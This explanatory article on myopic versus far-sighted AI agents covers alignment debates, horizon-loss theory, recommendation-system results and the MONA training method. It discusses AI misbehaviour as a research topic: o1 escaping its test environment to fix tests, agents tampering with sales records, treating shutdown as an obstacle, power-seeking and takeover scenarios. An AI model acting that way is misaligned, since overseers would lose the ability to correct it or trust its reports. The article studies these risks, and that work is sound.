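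Defenders of tool AI have replied that agents are useful but that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict large collections of existing data. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models become more like agents as developers train them to solve harder problems. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model showed unexpected initiative, but again within a single short task.

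### How much a better overseer would help

Supporters of myopic training hope to make the overseer more capable than the agent by giving the overseer AI help. In amplification, the overseer breaks a hard judgment into smaller questions and gives these to AI assistants. In debate, one AI looks for faults in another's proposal, so the judge and the first AI together oversee the second. The agent could then be better than any unaided human without being better than its overseer. It would still be worth training because it would be much faster than the overseer.

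AI assistance would help most with the problems caused by the overseer's ignorance. An auditor with a strong Go program could have recognized that move 37 was good, and an auditor whose assistants had read every file in the airplane project could see why the tempering temperature mattered. The extra computation might be manageable if only a small fraction of steps needed an audit. The auditor would still have to be able to trust the assistants. AI overseers would also reduce the delays that Gwern describes, but fewer people would be involved.

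The Go program, however, learned which moves were good from the results of an enormous number of games. Developers can produce those results easily because the rules of Go are simple and a game is short. Nobody can run millions of product launches, so an overseer who judges launches has far fewer results to learn from, as do AI assistants with the same records.

Smarter assistants would help less with the laser standard problem, because they might still not know what the AI already knew. A longer episode would help more. If the AI bought the document at step 3 and submitted a laser design for scoring at step 30 of the same episode, it would have its own reason to buy the document only when it needed it. The problem is severe for an agent that looks one step ahead, but bounded agents in general have it only when the information is useful in a later episode.

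The email example depends most directly on the horizon, though a better overseer would still help by predicting replies more accurately. Failing to predict chance events does little harm by itself. A good email may go unanswered because the supplier is on holiday, and then an accurate estimate of the email's value is a better training signal than the lack of a reply. The loss comes mainly from mistakes the overseer makes repeatedly. Suppose the overseer likes long, detailed emails but suppliers don't read them. Given enough emails, training on replies would make the agent write shorter ones, even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. Training on approval would keep producing long emails until the overseer noticed that few suppliers were answering and changed how it scored them.

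## The case that a working composition is itself far-sighted

Some researchers argue that a chain of short episodes that can finish a hard, years-long project is itself a far-sighted optimizer, contrary to what both supporters and critics of bounded agents assume. If the chain finishes such a project, they argue, then something in it chose steps for their effects years later. That could be the agent, the overseer, or whatever assigns work to the agents. On this view, dividing the work into short episodes only moves the foresight and the danger that comes with it.

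Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known defenders of this view. Its supporters often present it as a dilemma. Suppose developers train a short-sighted model to imitate a far-sighted process they trust, such as a huge group of people consulting one another about a problem. A crude imitation would lose the planning that made the group useful and be too weak for the job, while a faithful one would be dangerous because it would keep any scheming the group would have done along with the planning.

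Supporters of imitation accept that a copy of a deceptive process will deceive people. They would choose a process that isn't deceptive, and copy it only because the real group would be far too slow and expensive to run. This works only if the process is both trustworthy and capable enough, and the copy is accurate enough that its errors don't build up over an enormous amount of work.

### Three meanings of "far-sighted"

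People who call a chain of agents far-sighted may be making any of three claims:

- **Steering:** the chain brings about a particular distant outcome, and would still do so if suppliers went bankrupt or experiments failed along the way.
- **Selection:** somebody or something shaped the chain by its distant results, for example by training on sales figures a year later.
- **Goals:** some part of the chain cares about distant outcomes, so it would make sacrifices or resist interference to bring them about.

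The outcome a larger process works towards can differ from what the agents within it want. A building firm may work for five years to finish a tower, though many of its bricklayers may care only about Friday's pay. Evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants, but people invented birth control.

Any chain of episodes that reliably completes long projects steers toward long-term outcomes, almost by definition. How much steering a project requires varies a lot. Carlsmith points out that "the drinking water next year is not poisoned" is a much broader target than "my company makes a billion dollars by the end of next year", so it takes less steering to hit. The usual argument about power-seeking is about an agent with long-term goals of its own, so showing that a chain steers is not enough to make the argument apply to it.

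### A plan and the command that runs it

In a 2021 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, discussed whether an AI could be superb at planning without being the kind of agent that pursues its plans. Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied that a plan is already a path through time to a chosen outcome. He argued that the far-sightedness is in "the work you're trying to do", so it doesn't matter what sort of system does it. In his view, an AI that designs molecular machines is about as dangerous when a person retypes its DNA sequences into an email as when it sends them to the laboratory itself.

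In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, a malfunctioning time machine emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but if machines that kill its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it may well emit designs for them. The danger comes from how strongly the outputs are tied to the outcome.

Ngo then proposed a planner that works on hypothetical situations. Its plans would achieve a goal if somebody carried them out in the situation described, but the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that training would reliably produce it. He added that a plan able to corrupt its imaginary operators might also corrupt the real operators who read it. If somebody describes the real world to the planner as its hypothetical, the planner becomes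 the dangerous kind without any internal change.

Soares, who was moderating, noted that describing actions is still different from executing them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the frightening thing. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system. Here, the command would pass each plan to a program that carries it out.

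This is a good argument that a strong planner steers and that people could easily turn it into an agent, but it doesn't show that the planner has a goal. Carlsmith replies that the wrong outer command can make many things dangerous, including a perfectly aligned AI, and that being easy to misuse is different from raising the same alignment concerns. Developers need to control who runs the planner and what they connect it to in either case, but a planner with a goal of its own may also work against those controls.

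The two debaters were also thinking about different amounts of work. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was a swarm of microscopic machines that melts the world's graphics processors. Ngo had in mind systems somewhat better than people at research, and asked whether training could make them spend 99 percent of their effort on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing those microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also agreed that AI already outperformed people at quite a few tasks without a search general enough to even try to take over the world. So the argument gives little reason to fear a chain that designs a slightly cheaper laser sensor. It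 has force when the project needs much more search than people can do or check.

Ngo suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained with an attention window of roughly 380 tokens, could handle about 4,000. If that pattern is common, an agent may stay coherent, and so keep pursuing its goals, for much longer than its training episodes.

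### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) connects long projects to something closer to a goal. An AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, regardless of what was going on inside it.

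The AI systems of 2023 were poor at large, novel engineering projects and showed little of this kind of wanting. Soares claims these were more or less the same fact. A long project keeps running into unexpected obstacles, and a system that switched to a new goal at each one would never finish. He expects AI systems to want more, in this sense, as they get better at long tasks.

So far this is a claim about steering, and Soares himself calls it almost tautological. His second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that the target the AI keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained or asked for. Early humans might have looked to an alien observer as if they wanted to maximize their descendants, when they actually wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Developers could similarly discover too late that they have built an AI that is good at removing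 obstacles in general but has the wrong target, and that it treats their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics accept that a capable language model will suggest ways around obstacles if somebody asks how to achieve X. If the model is connected to a program that carries out its suggestions, the combination may well achieve X, and by Soares's definition it wants X. But if the user asks for Y instead, it will work on Y. The arguments for catastrophe depend on a want that people cannot see or change, and the critics say Soares's definition blurs the difference between that and a want the user can change with a new request. In their example, a reviewer rates an AI's actions every hour by how useful they look for an objective six months away. The AI might help reach the objective while wanting, at most, a good rating for the hour.

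Defenders reply that an AI can't fully plan a long project in advance. A plan for a program of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and a surprising result often requires rethinking the whole problem. Somebody therefore has to keep running the AI as events unfold, just as a chess program has to see each reply before it chooses its next move. That seems right, but it only shows that the project needs reasoning throughout. The hourly reviewer already asks for fresh reasoning every hour, and it is still an open question whether all those answers come from one lasting goal.

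A better reply is to treat the whole system as the agent. The model may have no particular goal even though the system persistently pursues one. As projects get harder, developers have reason to let the system remove more obstacles without asking permission. The goal would then be in the prompt and the surrounding program, where people can read it, unless further training on results moves it into the model.

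In a later review of the essay, Byrnes describes the connection through two reactions to the observation that models don't push hard towards long-term goals. People worried about AI are relieved, while investors see a defect and pay to have it fixed. But he doesn't think the connection proves that disaster will follow. An AI could also want to act with integrity, and care about that more than its long-term goals when the two conflict. Developers could design what it wants so that turning on people never looks attractive to it, which is the aim of process-based supervision. Or people could not build AIs that pursue long projects autonomously.

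### When approval equals long-run value

The critics of myopic training in the 2020 debate had a formal version of the claim that foresight only moves. Let Q\*(s, a) be the optimal action value, meaning the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)],

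where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. An optimal far-sighted agent always picks the action with the highest Q\*. A one-step agent picks the action with the highest approval, M(s, a). If the overseer sets M equal to Q\*, both agents follow the same rule and, ties aside, do the same thing in every state.

For example, suppose sending an email earns nothing this week and 10 next week, while tidying files earns 2 this week and nothing later. With γ = 0.9 per week, Q\* is 9 for the email and 2 for the tidying. A one-step agent that receives those numbers as approval sends the email, even though it gives no weight to next week's reward.

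The equivalence also runs the other way. Take any bounded approval function M and give a far-sighted agent, with γ below 1, the reward

R = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′).

Most terms cancel in the sum of discounted rewards over a whole run, leaving the approval of the first action minus a penalty for each later action that had less than the highest approval available. The agent therefore does best by taking the most approved action every time, as the one-step agent does.

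A short horizon therefore does not by itself limit what an agent will do. The best policy for a badly chosen reward might include tampering with sales records. If approval equals that reward's Q\*, the tampering gets a high score and the one-step agent tampers. The foresight is in the approval scores, which supports the claim about steering. It also supports the claim about selection if developers fitted the scores to long-run results.

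Equivalent agents can still have different goals. The two agents match as long as the scores keep coming, even though the far-sighted agent values the rest of the project and the other values its next score. If the overseer stopped scoring halfway through, only the far-sighted agent would have a reason to carry on. Matching some far-sighted agent is also weak evidence of danger, because the construction works for every M. Even a table of random scores is the Q\* of some reward function, and nobody expects an agent that follows random scores to seek power.

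No real overseer knows Q\*, so the effect of small errors in approval matters a lot. Supporters of myopic training mainly replied that such errors are unlikely to make a catastrophic policy the best one, whereas small errors in a reward can.

The algebra helps explain why. Suppose a reward function wrongly gives 100 points for reaching a state where the agent controls its own sales records. With γ = 0.99, the mistake adds about 90 to the value of an action ten steps earlier that leads there, so the agent has a reason to head for that state from many steps away. If an overseer instead wrongly gives 100 points of approval to one action in that state, the agent will take the action if it happens to arrive there, but the mistake gives it no reason to go there. The equivalent reward R has the same protection, because its second term subtracts from each step's reward the high approval that the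 step leads to. People who write a reward for sales or points don't normally include such a term.

The critics answered that the protection works only if the overseer's mistakes are independent of each other. To train a useful agent, the overseer has to approve steps because of what they lead to. An overseer who wrongly believes that the agent should control the records will therefore approve all ten steps towards it. And an overseer who would notice an unauthorized power grab could penalize it in the reward instead.

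Both sides discussed an agent that collects berries. If it is rewarded for each berry, a capable agent has a reason to take over the world to collect more. An overseer who approves of steps towards more berries has a similar aim, but would see the takeover begin and disapprove. The supporters thought people were better at judging actions than at writing rewards, partly because people often judge by habit and rule. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and they don't usually reach that judgment by adding up consequences. The two sides eventually agreed that they differed mainly on whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences.

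That probably depends on the step. An overseer can apply a rule like "Don't alter the records" without predicting anything, but choosing between two unfamiliar research strategies requires a prediction, and the overseer's errors in predicting can spread across many steps. Approval is therefore more dependable for ruling out bad steps than for finding brilliant ones.

### The service that combines the others

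Drexler's comprehensive AI services (CAIS) proposal, which would replace one general agent with many bounded services, faces the same objection. Soares told him that the separate AIs would either lack the heart of intelligence, and so be irrelevant, or that one of them would contain enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem. Ngo similarly argues in *Comments on CAIS* that weaker services are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

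Ngo argues that even if every other service is bounded, combining them for a new task takes a broad understanding of the world. A coordinating service trained to do this for any task would probably need superhuman planning ability and arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this coordinator from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how competitive such a coordinator could be.

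Ngo also expects people to remove themselves from the system. When a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The AIs then merge into one system that both decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models.

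The prediction about the chief executive supports the claim about goals, but only because somebody gives the system a goal. The structure of the services doesn't force anyone to do that. The coordinator is a harder case because the work itself creates the need for one. Even so, people could ask a short-horizon system every morning which service to use next, and judge its answer that day. Ngo would have to show that such a coordinator does much worse than one with long episodes.

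Drexler also replies that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, because its members can compete with and criticize each other. He argues that this can work even if the services are very intelligent, since they may still find it hard to collude if people set them up carefully. Ngo thinks superintelligent services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than superintelligent agents, but he worries that agents would eventually overtake the services.

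### The paperclip script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* includes a short story in which a system becomes far-sighted although none of its parts are. A developer builds a text-prediction model with no wants and no memory, limited to about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

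The developer doesn't run the script, but the story describes what might have happened if it had been run. One copy of the model notices that the copies are badly coordinated and writes a program to coordinate them. Others add error handling and a shared database. One branch becomes better organized than the rest and shuts them down. Before long, a "civilization of programs" is optimizing for paperclips, although the model inside it hasn't become any smarter. The model was good at answering questions, and it wrote the first script because a script that acts like an agent was a good answer.

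In terms of the three claims, the loop steers towards paperclips, selection begins when the better-organized branch survives, and the underlying model never acquires a goal. The story is a coherent account of how harmless parts could form a dangerous whole, but it assumes the hardest steps, such as code that keeps working as it grows and copies that can reorganize the system in ten-second thoughts. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents a high-level intuition as an argument, and that its separation of agency from optimization power fails on any reasonable definition of the two.

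Carlsmith cites the story when discussing how people could turn a short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. But he argues that the AI in his billion-dollar example wants only the reward for today's suggestion, so thinking about next year gives it no long-term reason to seek power.

The story's ending fits this reply. The developer reads the script, finds it unwise and moves on, and the model does nothing to change the developer's mind. The story's author accepts that refusing would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the code run.

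This protection covers only the AI's own motives. Carlsmith notes that if the user can't tell which plans are legal and ethical, the plans the AI writes could have final goals that create the usual incentives. A user might approve a plan to buy a supplier, then a data center, then a lobbying firm, because each purchase looks sensible. The AI would have wanted only three good ratings, but whoever or whatever carried out the plan would control the supplier, the data center and the lobbying firm.

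## How much a shorter horizon costs

A short horizon doesn't reduce a project's value when the best action for the episode is also the best action for the project. Otherwise, the loss depends on how often the two actions differ and how much more value the project's best action would have produced. The loss can be calculated exactly for a small invented project.

### A 20-week project

Suppose an agent works on a project for 20 weeks and spends each week on either a quick fix or groundwork, such as writing automated tests. A quick fix is worth 1 that week and nothing afterwards. Groundwork is worth nothing that week but 0.5 in every later week of the project. The agent's objective counts only the value that arrives during the current episode, though all groundwork carries over into later episodes.

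If k weeks of the episode remain after the current one, groundwork adds 0.5 × k to the episode's reward, and a quick fix adds 1. The agent therefore lays groundwork when k is 3 or more. When k is 2, both options add the same reward, and this agent takes the quick fix.

| Episode length | What the agent does | Weeks of groundwork | Project total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Quick fixes only | 0 | 20 |
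| 5 weeks | Groundwork in the first 2 weeks of each episode | 8 | 56 |
| 10 weeks | Groundwork in the first 7 weeks of each episode | 14 | 83 |
| 20 weeks | Groundwork in the first 17 weeks | 17 | 96.5 |

With five-week episodes, for example, the agent lays groundwork in weeks 1, 2, 6, 7, 11, 12, 16 and 17. Each piece yields 0.5 a week, and they last 19, 18, 14, 13, 9, 8, 4 and 3 weeks respectively. That adds up to 88 weeks at 0.5, or 44. The 12 quick fixes add another 12, for a total of 56.

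The agent loses value near the end of each episode. In week 5, groundwork would add 7.5 to the project's total over the remaining 15 weeks, but the agent takes the quick fix because none of that value arrives before the episode ends. If the agent chose groundwork whenever the two options were equal, the total would rise to 71 with five-week episodes and 88 with ten-week episodes.

A horizon that moves forward with the agent would avoid the loss. An agent that always considered the current week and the next three would lay groundwork until week 17 and earn the full 96.5. But the period it cared about would have no fixed end, whereas the safety argument for BoMAI depends on the episode ending before the door opens.

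### Adding an overseer's estimate

Suppose the episodes last one week, but an overseer adds an estimate of the work's future benefit to each week's reward. If the estimates are correct, in the first week the agent compares 9.5 for groundwork with 1 for a quick fix. It then makes the same choices as the 20-week agent and reaches the same total of 96.5.

An overseer who sees only half of the true benefit still gets a total of 95, because the agent stops laying groundwork only two weeks too early. If the overseer sees a quarter, the agent stops after week 11 and the total is 86. At an eighth, it stops after week 3 and the total is 44. At a tenth, groundwork looks worth only 0.95 even in the first week, so the agent never lays any and the total is 20.

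Rough foresight is therefore enough as long as the overseer's errors stay below a threshold. The overseer who halves every benefit is wrong by 4.75 in the first week, but this does no harm because the overseer still scores groundwork higher than a quick fix.

This overseer's mistake is unusually harmless, though, because it shrinks every benefit by the same factor. Suppose there is a third option, showy groundwork, which is never worth anything but which the overseer values at 0.6 per later week, while still valuing real groundwork correctly at 0.5. The agent spends the first 18 weeks on showy groundwork and finishes with a total of 2, far worse than with no estimate.

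Longer episodes make the overseer's job easier. If episodes last five weeks and the overseer's estimate includes only a tenth of the benefits that arrive after each episode, the project earns 78, compared with 56 without any estimate. The same estimate doesn't help the agent with one-week episodes.

### How the loss depends on the horizon and the estimate

A standard result describes this tradeoff for a much wider range of tasks. An agent plans H steps ahead, adds an estimate of the value of the state it would reach, takes the first action and then plans again. Let ε be the largest error in the value estimate for any state. With a perfect model of the world and a perfect search, a theorem in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) implies that the agent loses at most

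2γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H)

of the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would expect. Setting H to 1 gives the older bound for one-step agents, 2γε / (1 − γ), which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates. If γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the bound is 38 for one step, 6.8 for five, 3.0 for ten and 1.1 for twenty. Halving the error in the estimate halves the bound.

That agent's horizon moves forward with it. A result in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) is closer to a chain of episodes. It covers a task of fixed length T that the planner divides into blocks of h steps, with a value estimate at each boundary. If each update of the estimate adds an error of at most ε, the loss is at most

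(2T / h) × ε.

For a 20-week task, that is 40ε with one-week blocks and 8ε with five-week blocks. Longer blocks help because errors can enter at fewer boundaries.

Both bounds describe the worst case, which includes errors like the showy groundwork. The actual loss may be much smaller, as it was for the overseer who halved every benefit. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss when the agent's model is accurate.

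### Paying for progress

Developers can also supply foresight through reward shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. But a badly chosen bonus can backfire. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for starting groundwork and no penalty for abandoning it may repeatedly start and abandon the same piece.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The developer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that represents how promising it is. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

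γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With the added rewards, an agent that abandons the groundwork loses the reward it gained for starting it. Over a long run these rewards cancel, so a far-sighted agent's best policy stays the same whatever potential the developer chose. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

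In the 20-week project, a good potential is 0.5 × pieces of groundwork × weeks left. Laying groundwork in the first week raises it by 9.5. Each week after that, the potential falls by exactly what the groundwork yields that week. A one-week agent with this shaping compares 9.5 with 1, as it did with a correct overseer.

But the guarantee holds only for a far-sighted agent. A bad potential may slow that agent's learning, but it doesn't change which policy is optimal. A one-week agent never counts the later penalties that cancel the bonus, so it follows the potential whether it is good or bad. The equivalence between approval and Q\* implies the same dependence on the overseer.

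### When a shorter horizon does better

In the 20-week project, the agent knows exactly how much groundwork will earn. Real agents have to learn this from limited data, and planning further ahead can then make them perform worse.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the discount factor that measures success, γ_eval, from the possibly smaller γ that the agent uses to plan. The agent builds a model of the world from n observations of each action in each state, then follows the best plan according to that model. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most the sum of two terms:

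R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

and

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2 × S × A × P / δ) / 2n).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that are best in at least one possible world, given the rewards and γ. The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, which is zero when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

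The reason is overfitting, where a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. When γ is 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be best (ties aside). As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be best in some possible world, so a few misleading observations can easily make the agent pick a bad one.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. When the agent had between 5 and 50 short recordings to learn from, the best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps. It rose as the agent got more data.

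Short horizons have an advantage in long projects with few precedents. A company may have records of thousands of working weeks but only a handful of finished three-year projects, so an agent may know little about a decision's effects after three years. The advantage shrinks as the records grow, and somebody still has to judge success over the full three years to know which horizon works best.

### Training language model agents on long tasks

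Long episodes also make credit assignment noisier during training. If an agent gets one reward at the end of a task, the same good decision may lead to success in one attempt and failure in another because of what the agent did later. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) finds that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the task and argues that it makes training unstable. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that the variance also depends on the training method and the kinds of attempts the agent makes.

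In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) compared horizons directly. They linked school mathematics problems into chains, with each answer feeding into the next problem, and rewarded a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for the final answer. Before training, the model solved 3.6 percent of five-problem chains. Training only on those chains did not improve its performance on long chains, because it so rarely earned a reward.

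Training only on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains only slightly, from 35.1 to 39.4 percent, while adding a stage of training on two-problem chains raised it to 56.2 percent. Starting with single problems and gradually moving up to chains of five raised accuracy on five-problem chains to 9.8 percent. Motwani and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that lengthening the horizon gradually takes exponentially fewer training samples than starting at full length.

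The researchers think long chains require skills that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The untrained model solved 82.8 percent of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved about 68.5 percent of two-problem chains, but it solved about half that many. The test covered only chains of reasoning within one answer, not projects in which an agent acts and sees what happens.

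Developers of agents that act over many steps have also found that lengthening the horizon during training works. *Memory-R2* (2026) trains an agent to manage its memory over 8 sessions, then 16, then 32, because early mistakes spread through later sessions and make training on long runs from the start unstable. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gradually extends the time limit for an agent that works on very long tasks. Its 106-billion-parameter model beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking by 11.28 percent on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the horizon automatically during training, and the horizon settles in the same range whether it starts too long or too short.

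These results support using short episodes as a stage of training, but the developers were trying to get to longer ones. The results give no evidence that an agent should stay at a short horizon once training on longer episodes works.

Bounded designs rely on frequent rewards for individual steps. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that these rewards can also make training less stable if a rare action that happened to succeed gets too much credit. Correcting for this raised success rates by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points in two test environments, compared with an earlier step-by-step method.

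The evidence from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recordings, is also mixed. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested existing methods with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many stopped improving well below the best possible performance, and techniques that shorten the horizon helped substantially. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning only from segments of fixed length can make good and bad policies look identical, even with unlimited data. For example, cutting the records of the 20-week project into separate weeks would make a week of groundwork look no better than a week of doing nothing.

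### What recommendation systems gain from looking ahead

Some of the best measurements in working products come from recommendation systems, because a company can randomly assign users to a myopic or a longer-term version and compare the results. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an early example, a three-week test of a system called SlateQ on YouTube. The existing system ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement it expected. SlateQ replaced that prediction with one that also included engagement on later visits, and kept the same input features and network structure. Users of SlateQ spent significantly more time per session.

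Spotify found a much larger effect with podcasts. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a system that considered both how likely a user was to try a show and how many days the user would probably return to it over the next 60 days. In one test, this raised listening time from recommendations by 81 percent for the affected users, compared with a system that recommended whichever show a user was most likely to try. Maystre and colleagues explain that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

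At Pinterest the gains were far smaller. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) added predictions of what users would do later in a session to systems that had considered only immediate engagement. The share of successful searches rose by 0.25 percent. Sessions with at least one meaningful action, such as saving an image, rose by 0.15 percent in one part of the app and 0.14 percent in another. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that predicting later revisits increased clicks on revisited content by 0.95 to 1.42 percent in a separate two-month test with about 12 million users per group.

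These percentages measure different things. Spotify's 81 percent is a change in listening that came directly from particular recommendations, while Pinterest counted sessions in which users could do many other things. The horizons also differ, with Spotify looking 60 days ahead and Wang and colleagues mostly looking at the rest of a session. And more engagement may not be good for users. Still, the results fit the 20-week example, in which an agent with a short horizon does much worse when short-term results are a poor guide to long-term ones.

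Spotify's new system still chooses the highest-scoring show, one recommendation at a time, as a one-step agent does. Its foresight comes from the score, which includes a prediction that Spotify fitted to what earlier listeners did over 60 days. The test therefore measures how much is lost when the score leaves out long-term results. It also shows that a one-step agent can take those results into account once somebody includes a prediction of them in the score.

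Because the system had to wait 60 days for those results, it couldn't learn about new shows. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify used the first days of listening to predict the rest, based on how listening to older shows had developed. For each recommendation shown, the new system led to 7 percent more days of listening over the 60-day period than the one that waited, and over 50 percent more for recently released shows.

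In simulations with Spotify data, early signs were useful when a model had learned how they related to later results. A cruder method that looked only at whether users returned the next day did badly.

Wang and colleagues had a similar experience when they penalized images that users opened and closed within a second. Early results from the main feed looked good, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less often. The developers had to shorten the threshold to half a second for those users. An overseer who judged only the early results would have approved the first version.

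### The myopia gap in language models

Researchers can test myopia at a much smaller scale in language models. In ordinary transformer training, errors on later words also adjust the calculations the model did earlier, so training favours early calculations that help with later words. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) blocked those adjustments, so that each calculation was trained only to predict the next word. They call the resulting loss of performance the myopia gap.

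"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes two explanations for the useful information that models leave behind. In pre-caching, the model does work that is useless now in order to help later. With breadcrumbs, the work that helps most now also happens to be useful later, so even a myopic model does it.

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task that requires pre-caching. The model receives a series of random numbers and sometimes has to add up a function of the previous ten. An ordinary model calculates the function for each number as it arrives and stores the result. A myopic model isn't trained to do this, so it has to attempt all ten calculations at once. When every answer required the sum, the myopic model's error was 1.26, no better than always answering zero, while the ordinary model's was 0.0074.

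Myopic training made GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. When trained on passages of 64 tokens, the ordinary version had a prediction loss of 3.28 and the myopic version 3.40, where lower is better. A version that could not use information from earlier words had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. Most of the information it needed from earlier words was already computed at those words to predict the next one.

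Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size as pre-caching became more important. But these models had already had ordinary training, so some of the gap may come from having to unlearn habits formed in that training. Even the largest model is tiny by current standards, and the passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the small loss in GPT-2 is weak evidence that myopic training would only slightly reduce a modern model's performance on a long task.

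## Whether an overseer can supply the foresight

In the 20-week project, an agent that looked only one week ahead did as well as one that looked to the end when an overseer told it how much each week's work would be worth later. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which they designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. MONA depends on an overseer who can judge a step before seeing its results, and critics of bounded agents doubt that an overseer can do this.

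### Approval in place of later rewards

Ordinary training gives an agent foresight by passing later rewards back to the actions that led to them. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post that MONA's foresight instead comes entirely from the overseer, who gives more reward to actions that look useful for the future.

| Training method | What the agent's action maximizes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) + expected value of v(s′) |
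| MONA | r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) |

MONA keeps the immediate reward, r_I, but replaces the value function, v, with an approval reward, r_A. The approval reward is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, the overseer can give a single score that covers both rewards.

To make that estimate, the overseer can use the agent's explanation of its action, ask forecasters, or spend thousands of hours on research. But approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted. This rules out a common automatic method of scoring steps, which works backwards from whether the whole attempt succeeded.

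The idea goes back to approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected such an agent to fail more gently than one given a goal. If the overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would do careless work, but it would have no reason to hide the problem. Christiano also accepted that the agent's decisions would be only as good as the less able of the agent and the overseer could make them, because the agent acts only on what looks good to both.

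### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues say an agent has a control incentive on something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, and prove that the agent has a control incentive on something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximizing.

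In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and each of those states affects a reward the agent is trying to maximize. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all the later states and rewards in the episode. A MONA agent maximizes only its immediate reward and approval, so it has a control incentive on those two and on the state its action directly produces, but on nothing after that.

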